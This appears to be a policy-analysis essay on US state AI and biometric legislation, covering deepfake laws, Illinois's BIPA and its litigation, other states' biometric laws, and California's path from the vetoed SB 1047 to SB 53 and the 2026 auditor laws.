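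Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between Brookings's count of 260 AI measures of every kind and Ballotpedia's count of 335 bills on deepfakes alone. Ballotpedia used keyword searches and a manual review, and it includes bills since 2019 that extend a ban on child abuse images to "computer-generated" pictures. A bill like that may amend a few words of the criminal code without mentioning AI, so a researcher looking for AI legislation can easily miss it.

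Ballotpedia's count is the better guide to how readily these bills pass. By July 2025, Ballotpedia had found laws on sexual deepfakes in 45 states, 13 more than in January. According to its 2026 post *15 Deepfake Bills Enacted So Far This Year*, only Alaska, Missouri and Ohio still had no deepfake law of any kind. Another Brookings article also reports deepfake laws in more than half the states, especially on intimate images and child abuse material. Denford and colleagues assume that legislators broadly agree about sexual exploitation.

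### What legislators and the public say they want

Surveys can in principle show support for bills that never reach a vote. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

The answers changed a good deal as the questions became more specific:

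| Position | Share of respondents agreeing |
|---|---|
| AI needs careful management | 96% |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 73% |
| It is better to start regulating now than to wait | 65% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 64% |
| Would support requiring risk assessments for certain AI products | 45% |

Almost everyone surveyed agreed that AI needs careful management, but agreeing with that doesn't commit a legislator to supporting any law. Fewer than half would support requiring risk assessments, the survey item closest to the duties in the frontier AI laws. Requiring risk assessments was still the second most popular kind of legislation, after privacy, and support did not differ significantly between the parties.

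Democrats and Republicans differed on how strict the government should be. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Among Republicans, 53% preferred lighter oversight and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's AI expertise. This pattern may help explain why disclosure attracts votes from both parties. It would be harder to win such support for a state office that writes rules for developers, like the one New York created.

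Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a group to listen to on AI policy. If that holds for frontier bills, an endorsement from OpenAI or Anthropic would help a bill most among Republicans, and industry opposition would also hurt it most among them. The unanimous House vote in Illinois is consistent with this, but one vote cannot show how much of the support came from the endorsements and how much from the bill's contents.

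These results are weak evidence. The response rate was only 2%, and the legislators who answered may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample includes only about 43 Democrats, so even if they had been chosen at random, the margin of error on their percentages would be roughly 15 points either way. The survey also took place two years before SB 1047, when no state legislature was considering a frontier bill. A legislator who favoured risk assessments for "certain AI products" in early 2022 was probably thinking of hiring software or facial recognition.

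Claims about public opinion on SB 1047 also need care. In a California State Senate press release after the Assembly's vote, Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill, said that "the vast majority of Californians support this bill". According to the release, technology workers were even more likely than the general public to support it. Poll answers on a bill like this depend heavily on how the question describes it, because few people have read the text. Someone given one accurate description of SB 1047, that it makes companies test dangerous models for safety, may readily agree with it, then hesitate on hearing another, that it allows a penalty of 10% of a developer's training costs.

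Party differences among the public may also be growing. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that found no significant difference between parties in whether people considered AI governance important, and 2025 research that found widening divisions over how to govern AI. The votes on the frontier laws do not yet clearly show such a split, and it is least visible in Illinois, the most recent state to pass such a law.

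## Biometric privacy laws since 2008

No Illinois legislator voted against BIPA in 2008. In 2023, the fast-food chain White Castle estimated that the law could cost it more than $17 billion. Once companies learned how much such a law could cost them, it became much harder for other states to pass similar ones.

### Cheap to follow, expensive to break

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell or otherwise profit from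 the data, even if the person agrees.

Most of these requirements are easy to meet. An employer may make signing the release a condition of employment, so a company that wants fingerprint time clocks mainly needs a release form, a published policy and a deletion schedule.

BIPA became costly because it gives "any person aggrieved" a private right of action, with damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if higher. A winning plaintiff can also recover legal fees. Because the sums are fixed, nobody has to estimate what a fingerprint is worth, and lawyers can combine thousands of small claims into one class action.

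### How it passed

The ACLU of Illinois led the effort to pass the state's biometric privacy law, according to its page *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025). The bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a finger scan linked to their financial accounts, made the issue urgent. *Nervous System*, a column on the history of technology from the consultancy BRG, counts about three million customer fingerprints left behind by the company. Representative Kathleen Ryg, the House sponsor, told her colleagues that a bankruptcy court had approved the sale of the database, but BRG found no evidence that anyone ever sold or reused the fingerprints themselves. Legislators were therefore acting on a fear of misuse, which thousands of identifiable customers shared.

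The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008) lists votes of 58–0 in the Senate in April, 113–0 in the House on 30 May, and 42–0 in July, when the Senate accepted the House's changes. The Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008) shows that Ryg said in the debate, "I know of no opposition to the legislation," and that no member asked her a question.

Earlier in the same sitting, House members had argued at length over a bill on recycling electronic waste, asking about registration fees, penalties and which trade associations still objected. Nobody mentioned BIPA's damages clause, though it could cost a company far more than the recycling bill's fees.

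By then, amendments had exempted some of the groups most likely to object. As introduced, the bill covered public agencies as well as companies. The House removed state and local government, assigning a committee to study their practices instead, and exempted banks and government contractors. The Senate's earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* named Pay By Touch in its findings and listed banks among the places testing the system. The final findings mention neither. The companies still covered had little reason to lobby, since few of them scanned anyone in 2008.

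### How the cost became visible

Hardly anyone sued under BIPA until 2015, when lawyers filed the first few class actions. In one of them, the plaintiffs accused Facebook of applying face recognition to users' photos without consent.

The next year, eight years after BIPA passed, its Senate sponsor, Terry Link, introduced a bill to exclude photos posted online. It would have applied retroactively and ended the Facebook case, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Court rulings supercharge Illinois’ strongest-in-nation biometric privacy law* (2023). Link filed it just before the Memorial Day weekend, and it seemed set to pass quickly at the end of the session. The next day, the digital rights group EFF sent a letter of opposition co-signed by the ACLU of Illinois and other groups. The state's attorney general also objected, and Link then announced that he would not call a vote.

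Litigation grew quickly after *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in 2019. A theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent, and his mother sued. The Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that she did not have to show further harm, such as theft or misuse of the print. The ACLU welcomed the decision in *Ruling Is a Warning to Companies Collecting Biometric Scans Without Permission* and predicted that it would immediately affect the Facebook case. Facebook agreed in 2020 to settle for $650 million, and claimants received cheques for $397.

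Plaintiffs filed nearly 300 BIPA suits in 2019, almost four times as many as in 2018, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New research shows IL privacy lawsuits on the rise*. By March 2023, the total since about 2018 had passed 2,000. Many defendants were ordinary employers with fingerprint time clocks, a group not mentioned in the 2008 debate. In October 2022, the first jury to decide a BIPA case awarded $228 million against the railway company BNSF, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 violations. The judge later set the amount aside, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

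In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court issued two more rulings for plaintiffs. The first gave people five years to sue, not the one year businesses had argued for. The second came in *Cothron v. White Castle*, a suit by Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager who had to scan her finger whenever she opened her pay stubs or used the company's computers. The court held, by a vote of 4 to 3, that every scan, and every transmission of a scan to another company, was a separate violation. White Castle estimated its potential damages at $17 billion, based on as many as 9,500 current and former employees, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*.

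The majority did not think White Castle would have to pay so much. Inside Class Actions' *New BIPA claims accrue with every scan or transmission of biometric information* (2023) notes that the ruling left the amount of damages to the trial court's discretion. Capitol Fax's *Dems’ BIPA change assailed by business groups* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the justices also invited the legislature to say what it had intended.

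### One employee's fingerprint

Suppose an employee scans her finger four times a day: when she arrives, at the start and end of lunch, and when she leaves. She works 250 days a year, and her employer never asked for her consent. Over the five years for which she can sue, that makes 4 × 250 × 5 = 5,000 scans. The time clock also sends each scan to an outside payroll company without her consent.

In 2024, the Illinois General Assembly amended *740 ILCS 14/20* so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits only one violation. Repeated disclosures to the same recipient also count as one. The table gives the most the employee could recover, before legal fees.

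| Violation | Under *Cothron* | After the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, negligent | $5 million | $1,000 |
| Collection, intentional or reckless | $25 million | $5,000 |
| Collection and disclosure, negligent | $10 million | $2,000 |
| Collection and disclosure, intentional or reckless | $50 million | $10,000 |

Under the new rule, White Castle would owe its 9,500 workers at most $9.5 million for negligent collection alone, or $95 million if it had also disclosed the scans and acted recklessly throughout. A large chain could afford the first amount, but the $17 billion possible under the old rule would have been ruinous.

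### What the 2024 amendment left in place

When Senate Democrats proposed a one-violation rule in May 2023 to reduce the damages, business groups attacked it, Capitol Fax reported. The ACLU of Illinois, in *Protect BIPA* (2024), describes a push by the law's opponents to exempt whole industries, including data centers and trucking companies. The ACLU took no position on the 2024 amendment, and business groups split over it, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois Senate advances changes to biometric privacy law after business groups split* (2024).

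The amendment passed the Senate by 46 to 13 and the House by 81 to 30, with a few House Republicans joining the Democrats (Biometric Update's *Limit to accrual of biometric data privacy violation penalties a step away*). It also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as written consent. It kept the duty to get consent, the ban on sales, the fixed damages and the right to sue without proof of further harm. BIPA's critics needed a majority to change the law, and for years they couldn't assemble one.

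Courts are still deciding how much the amendment saves companies. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied it to cases already pending when it passed, reasoning that it changed only the remedy, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). JD Supra's *BIPA Bellwether* notes that the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expect smaller settlements.

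Very large claims are still possible. In June 2026, a federal judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go ahead (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). The case could be worth up to $32.5 billion, according to Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. That is $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. The amendment helps employers that scan the same people every day much more than a company with millions of users.

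### Texas and Washington

Texas adopted a biometric law in 2009 and Washington adopted one in 2017. Both laws leave enforcement to the state. The Texas law requires informed consent, limits how long companies may keep the data and restricts its sale. Its maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times BIPA's maximum of $5,000, according to *BIPA’s Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses* (2023) by Littler, a law firm that represents employers. Littler describes Washington's law as requiring written consent, but the statute lets a company instead give notice or offer a way to prevent later commercial use.

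For more than a decade the Texas law had little visible effect. Attorney General Ken Paxton brought the first suit under it in 2022, against Meta, over the same kind of face recognition in photos that had led to the Illinois case. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about biometrics, location tracking and private browsing.

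Meta paid Texas more than twice what it had paid under BIPA, although Texas has more than twice as many people as Illinois. The money went to the state rather than to the people whose faces Meta had scanned. A law that doesn't allow private suits can still cost a company a great deal, but only if an attorney general enforces it, and no Texas attorney general did so for 13 years. A small employer with an unlawful time clock faces much less legal risk in Texas than in Illinois. The frontier AI laws also depend on state enforcement, even in Illinois, where legislators had BIPA as a model.

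### Attempts to copy the right to sue

The law firm Littler, which argues for changes to BIPA, counts four biometric privacy bills in New York State between 2018 and 2023, all of which failed. It says they failed because they would have harmed employers. Most New York bills die in committee anyway, so these four failures are weak evidence for that explanation.

Vermont is better evidence because its governor gave his reasons. In 2024 the legislature passed a general privacy bill that would have let individuals sue large data companies over the misuse of sensitive data, including biometrics. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it and objected specifically to this private right of action, which he said would make Vermont more hostile to business than any other state. The House voted to override the veto, but the Senate did not. In Washington, a general privacy bill died in 2020 and 2021 after the two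 chambers disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue.

Opponents used Illinois as a warning. During debate over a federal privacy bill, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, which later fought SB 1047, told The Record that BIPA had made one plaintiffs' lawyer "incredibly rich" and kept some doorbell cameras out of the state. Mark Denzler of the Illinois Manufacturers' Association told Capitol News Illinois that a car company had dropped plans to test self-driving vehicles there. Representative Ann Williams defended the law, saying that without the threat of significant damages, large technology companies would treat violations as a cost of doing business. The argument continues in Massachusetts, where *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include* (Suresh, 2026) urged legislators in October to put a private right of action into the state's planned privacy law.

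This history fits the theory of organised opposition reasonably well. Illinois passed a strict rule while few firms were affected or paying attention, and the rule became hard for other states to copy once many firms were. But Texas left out private suits in 2009, six years before the first BIPA class actions, so legislators there cannot have been reacting to the cost of litigation in Illinois. Some states would probably have preferred public enforcement anyway.

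New York City adopted a biometric ordinance in 2021, after the Facebook settlement, that bans businesses from selling customers' biometric data and lets individuals sue for $500 or $5,000 per violation. It requires shops and restaurants to post a sign rather than obtain written consent, and a business can avoid a suit over a missing sign by putting one up within 30 days. Portland, Oregon, adopted a stricter law in 2020 that banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public and let people sue for $1,000 a day.

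Those are city ordinances, which do not need approval from two chambers and a governor. Washington's *My Health My Data Act* of 2023 is a harder case for the theory, because a state legislature passed it in the home state of Amazon and Microsoft, only two years after the general privacy bill failed there. The act requires consent for many uses of health data, which it defines to include biometrics, and allows private suits. Supporters presented it largely as protection for people seeking abortions after the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to one. Changing the policy area apparently made private suits acceptable to a legislature that had rejected them in a general bill. However, the act has no fixed damages, and a plaintiff must prove an injury to business or property. BIPA's combination of fixed damages and no need to prove further harm has been much harder for states to reproduce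 than the right to sue alone.

### Police facial recognition

BIPA's sponsors avoided a fight with the police by exempting government from the law. Legislators who later restricted police use of facial recognition could not exempt government, and several of their bans were short-lived.

In 2021 Virginia prohibited local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. The bill had broad support from both parties and took effect on 1 July. Police organisations then pressed for the technology's return, and in 2022 the legislature passed a law allowing it from 1 July that year. Under the new law, the software must score at least 98% for accuracy in a federal evaluation, police may use it only for listed purposes, and a match alone cannot justify a warrant.

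New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and in July 2022 allowed it again for investigating violent crime. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023 because legislators did not renew it.

BIPA went 16 years without a major amendment, while Virginia's ban lasted one year. The police felt the ban's effect immediately because it took away a tool they wanted to use, whereas most companies under BIPA learned what the law could cost them when they were sued years later. The Virginia ban also specified that a later act of the legislature could end it. In September 2026, members of Congress proposed a similar rule for federal agencies, with a moratorium on biometric surveillance systems that Congress has not explicitly authorised (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

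### The laws of 2025 and 2026

States have kept extending biometric protection, mostly through general privacy laws. Only Illinois, Texas and Washington have separate biometric statutes, but more than 20 states give biometric data extra protection in a broader law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math*, published in September 2026. Colorado's biometric rules, in effect since July 2025, require consent and a written retention policy much as BIPA does, but only public officials can enforce them. In 2025 Montana and Connecticut added protection for neural data, which devices record from a person's nervous system. Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* treats neural data privacy as a growing field of state law.

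Companies are contesting what counts as biometric data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislatures across the country are considering a new exemption that has reopened the question. Littler argued in 2023 that workplace scanners store only an encrypted string of numbers, from which nobody could realistically reconstruct a fingerprint. BIPA's text largely rules out that argument, because it covers information based on a fingerprint "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared" if a company uses it to identify someone.

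In 2025, Texas amended its biometric law so that the consent rules no longer apply to training or offering an AI system. A developer can now train an image model on Texans' faces without asking them, for example, but the consent rules still apply if someone uses the model to identify a particular person.

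## California from SB 1047 to SB 53

Hardly any company paid attention to BIPA in 2008, but by late summer 2024 most large AI developers had taken a position on SB 1047. So had Hollywood actors, two of the world's most cited AI researchers and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

Senator Scott Wiener, whose San Francisco district includes the headquarters of leading AI companies, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups officially co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. In California, outside organisations that formally back a bill can also be called co-sponsors.

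### The amendments of 2024

The stricter changes to SB 1047 came from the Assembly's privacy committee, which added outside audits and removed the limited duty exemption. Most later changes weakened the bill.

In July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company objected to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to penalties the state could seek before any harm occurred. In August, as the bill left the Assembly's suspense file, Wiener dropped the agency and limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He also removed criminal liability for false statements to the state. The amended bill replaced the requirement to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take reasonable care, a standard familiar to courts from accident cases.

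Another August change set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuned versions. It addressed the concerns of programmers who build on free models and feared becoming liable for them. The bill kept a Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve the state's regulations before they took effect, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex.

These concessions won Wiener less support than he might have hoped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs anti-deepfake laws* (Meyer, 2024) counts Anthropic among the supporters, which slightly overstates its position. OpenAI came out against the bill after the amendments.

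### Allies, opponents and lobbying money

Meta had a particular reason to object, because it gives away its Llama models and many start-ups build products on them. Meta and the start-ups warned that they would stop building AI or leave the state if they were liable for what other people did with their programs, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report republished as GovTech's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*. Meta also held events in San Francisco to rally start-ups against the bill. Google and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it.

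Pelosi and other leading Democrats in Congress worried that the bill would stifle innovation in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Newsom therefore faced pressure from his own party as well as from companies.

Academics were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, also supported it, as did the National Organization for Women, youth groups, some doctors and many members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, including its president, Fran Drescher.

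Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the California legislature, the governor's office and state agencies on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, the Los Angeles Times found. California requires companies to disclose their total spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each, so the amount spent on SB 1047 is unknown. An even split across two dozen policies would put about $33,000 toward each, but a company concerned mainly with SB 1047 might have spent most of its money on that bill. The total also excludes spending after June, when the legislature held its final votes and the governor decided whether to sign the bill.

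Newsom had older ties to the industry. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the attempt to recall him. But these donations came well before SB 1047, and donors do not all want the same thing from a governor.

### Three objections in the veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he accepted much of Wiener's case. In his message to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that a state has no role in addressing threats to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He objected to the way SB 1047 chose its targets and to the evidence behind it.

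Newsom argued first that size is a poor guide to danger. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, he said, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. The premise is reasonable, and even defenders of computing thresholds regard them as a rough filter. But it is a reason to cover more models or add tests below the threshold, not to leave the largest models without rules in the meantime. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, so by then he did not consider a size threshold disqualifying.

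Newsom also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 arguably did this better than SB 53, the law he signed, because it let a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power and left only a yearly review by the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Changing the definition in SB 53 therefore requires new legislation.

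Newsom objected that SB 1047 took no account of where a model was used. It would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. For example, the developer of a model that summarises office emails would have had the same duties whether or not the model also helped to run a power station. Newsom described the bill correctly, but whether this is a fault depends on the danger in question. A model that makes mistakes is more dangerous in a power station than in an office, so rules against mistakes should depend on where people use it. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot. SB 1047 was mostly concerned with deliberate misuse of this kind. SB 53 also takes no account of where a model is used.

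Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered Newsom's veto message line by line on his blog, thezvi. He argued that the safeguards Newsom considered stringent mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair account of much of the bill, but it leaves out the conditional ban on releasing models.

Newsom's complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of what AI systems can do and how fast their abilities are growing. He noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was still writing its guidance on national security risks. The lack of an agreed test for unreasonable risk supports his complaint. Yet he also said the state should not wait for a disaster, and he did not specify what evidence short of a disaster would be enough.

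In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since some of the leading minds in AI had helped to craft it. This is a weak answer, because experts can draft a bill well and still lack good data on the risk. The press release also cites a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey is relevant, but it measures how worried researchers were and isn't the analysis Newsom asked for.

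Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave a better reply, saying that catastrophic threats may appear quickly, so the veto was a gamble with public safety. His argument works even if the evidence is incomplete, because it concerns the risk of waiting for more. Newsom did not weigh that risk against the risk of acting too early, and their disagreement depends largely on how the two compare.

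Wiener also complained that Newsom's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. He thought the criticisms conflicted, because Newsom faulted the bill both for covering too few models and for burdening the ones it covered.

Newsom's veto message may not fully explain why he vetoed the bill. Twelve days earlier, he had publicly worried about its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Fortune, 2024), but in the message he referred only to innovation in general. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's co-sponsors cited the same number in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) as the reason the veto would set back responsible AI far beyond California.

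### Twelve days in September 2024

On 17 September Newsom had signed three election deepfake bills, AB 2355, AB 2655 and AB 2839. He signed them on stage at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, during an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. AB 2655, which dealt with platforms, covered only those with at least one million California users. AB 2839 partly extended an existing ban, lengthening the period it covered before an election from 60 days to 120.

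GovTech reported that he called these bills "surgical" and contrasted them with SB 1047. He said he was trying to separate the demonstrable risks of AI from the hypothetical ones.

The two decisions make an unusually good comparison because the same governor was acting on bills from the same legislature in the same month, with the same economy to protect. Newsom was willing to regulate AI and to burden large technology companies, since AB 2655 applied to Meta's platforms. A general reluctance to regulate the state's biggest industry therefore cannot explain why he signed one set of bills and vetoed the other.

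But the bills differed in almost every other way. SB 1047 had far more organised opposition, addressed harm that had not yet happened, and required a judgment about risk that no standard test could settle. Two decisions aren't enough to show which of these differences mattered. Chance may also have played a part. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was the rare sort of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was", if that person was persuasive enough.

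Before Newsom signed the deepfake bills, Musk had shared a doctored video in which a fake voice made Vice President Kamala Harris appear to call herself a "diversity hire", and Newsom had promised to outlaw such fakes. He later said that misleading videos of Harris on Musk's platform had prompted him to sign the bills. Nobody had shown that the videos changed any votes, so the risk was "demonstrable" only in the sense that somebody had already done what the bills would forbid. By that standard, the state could not have enacted SB 1047 until a model had helped somebody attempt an attack, and Newsom himself said the state should not wait for that.

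Newsom's other decisions on technology bills help to separate some of the explanations.

| Bill | Subject | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2655 (2024) | Election deepfakes on large platforms | Signed |
| SB 976 (2024) | "Addictive" social media feeds for minors | Signed |
| Truck bill (2024) | Human operators in heavy driverless trucks | Vetoed |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier models, with a conditional release ban | Vetoed |
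| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier models, with transparency duties | Signed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Signed |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Companion chatbots, with stricter limits | Vetoed |

Newsom also vetoed bills on narrow subjects. He rejected the truck bill, which the Teamsters union backed, the same weekend he vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 the legislature sent him two bills on companion chatbots, and he vetoed the one that the privacy group EPIC said had more substantial limits. That autumn he signed a frontier AI bill. He seems to have cared more about how much a bill demanded of companies than about whether it regulated a use of AI or a model.

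SB 976 is an exception to this pattern. Newsom signed it despite opposition from NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that represented Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon. Industry opposition could evidently be overcome, at least for a bill about harms to children that parents could see at home.

Newsom and Democrats in the legislature also shelved a narrow bill that would have made Google and Meta pay news outlets for distributing their work. Google and newspaper publishers instead agreed to a deal under which the company and the state were expected to spend $250 million over five years. Because the bill was shelved, it would not appear in a count of vetoes. It would have helped an identifiable group and addressed a harm that was already happening, but it failed against companies with a great deal of money at stake.

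### Whether either side cited the narrow laws

Newsom pointed to the narrow bills in his message vetoing SB 1047. He opened by praising the legislature for proposals on current risks, including deepfakes and threats to the democratic process. Near the end, he mentioned the "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

That day, the governor's office also listed the AI bills he had signed, including all three election deepfake bills, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). The release gives the total as 17 but lists 18 bills. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* uses the higher number, so the discrepancy is probably due to a miscount rather than a different definition of an AI bill.

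On the substitution view, officials use narrow laws to show that they are regulating AI when they reject a frontier bill. Newsom could thus veto SB 1047 and still present himself as the country's most active regulator of AI. But he never claimed that the bills he signed dealt with the same danger, and he promised to work on legislation for catastrophic risk. The closest to a replacement was SB 896, which he signed on the day of the veto. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse the threats that AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. SB 1047 would have required developers, rather than a state agency, to assess such dangers.

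Two other laws on the list resemble SB 53 more than the deepfake laws do. AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. SB 942 requires them to mark what their systems generate and to offer tools for detecting it. Newsom was thus already willing in 2024 to put duties on developers if those duties were limited to disclosure.

In his statement after the veto, Wiener named data privacy and net neutrality (rules against internet providers favouring some traffic) as precedents for California's leadership, but mentioned neither deepfake nor biometric laws. One press release is limited evidence, but if the precedent view were right, one would expect the sponsor of a frontier bill to mention a deepfake law signed less than two weeks earlier. SB 53 uses nearly the same definition of "artificial intelligence" as AB 2885, another bill from September 2024, but like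 the borrowed definition in Illinois, this is weak support for the precedent view.

On 17 September Newsom and Drescher, of the actors' union, announced two laws that limit the use of AI copies of performers without proper consent. Drescher also urged him to sign SB 1047. A group that had won narrow laws was now working for a broad one, as the precedent view predicts. But the two laws may equally have made it easier for Newsom to disappoint the union on SB 1047, because he had just given its members the protection they needed most.

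### The expert report changes the question

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to help the state write workable rules. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed the bill, so its supporters had some reason to worry about what the group would produce.

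The group published a draft in March 2025, almost six months after the veto. The Governor of California (2025) announced it in a release that again mentioned the deepfake laws he had signed. The final version followed on 17 June, and the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a basis for "workable guardrails".

The argument over SB 1047 was about whether frontier models were dangerous enough to justify limits on their release. Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on how the state could find out, which greatly weakened Newsom's complaint about evidence. A release ban needs some agreement on what counts as too dangerous, but a disclosure rule can be justified by the lack of such agreement, because it produces the missing information. Wiener could support the rule as a first step and Newsom as a response to uncertainty, without having to agree on what the information would show.

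The timing also helped, because Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws when the report came out, as GovTech noted. The experts argued that California could be a model for well-balanced policy elsewhere. A moderate law would be easier to defend in Washington than another bill like SB 1047.

In the end Wiener got only half of the plan, disclosure without verification, because SB 53 lost its audit clause before it passed.

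### How SB 53 became acceptable

SB 53 began with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which had been the least controversial parts of SB 1047. Wiener added the transparency duties after the final report.

Legislators then narrowed the bill late in the session. They removed the attorney general's power to change its coverage, limited the safety framework to large developers, and simplified what those developers must disclose. They exempted risks from lawful federal government activity. They also excluded losses in share value, so a model that caused only a stock market fall would not count as causing a catastrophe. These changes are consistent with Winshell's account of industry lobbying.

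Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though it had written only a hesitant letter about SB 1047. It said that it had considered the lessons of the earlier bill and would prefer a federal law, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. OpenAI also preferred national rules. It had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had already made comparable commitments to the federal government or under Europe's code of practice. OpenAI was asking for less than a veto, and it assumed that some regulation was coming.

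The Hill reported that Newsom hinted at his support a week before signing the bill. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he said that the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. The Governor of California (2025) also stressed that the law built on the experts' recommendations and would help win public trust.

Newsom's three objections to SB 1047 in 2024 do little to explain why he signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by size and ignores how they are used. Only his objection about evidence had been addressed. The biggest change was the lower cost to developers, which late amendments reduced further.

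### Attempts to go beyond SB 53 in 2026

The missing verification returned the following year in voluntary form, through two laws that do not require developers to hire an assessor or auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed both in September 2026.

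SB 813 appeared more ambitious in July, when its official subject was a "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The signed law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. McNerney credited the idea of independent assessment to Newsom's expert panel. Curi (2026), in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two bills, OpenAI after a late change of position.

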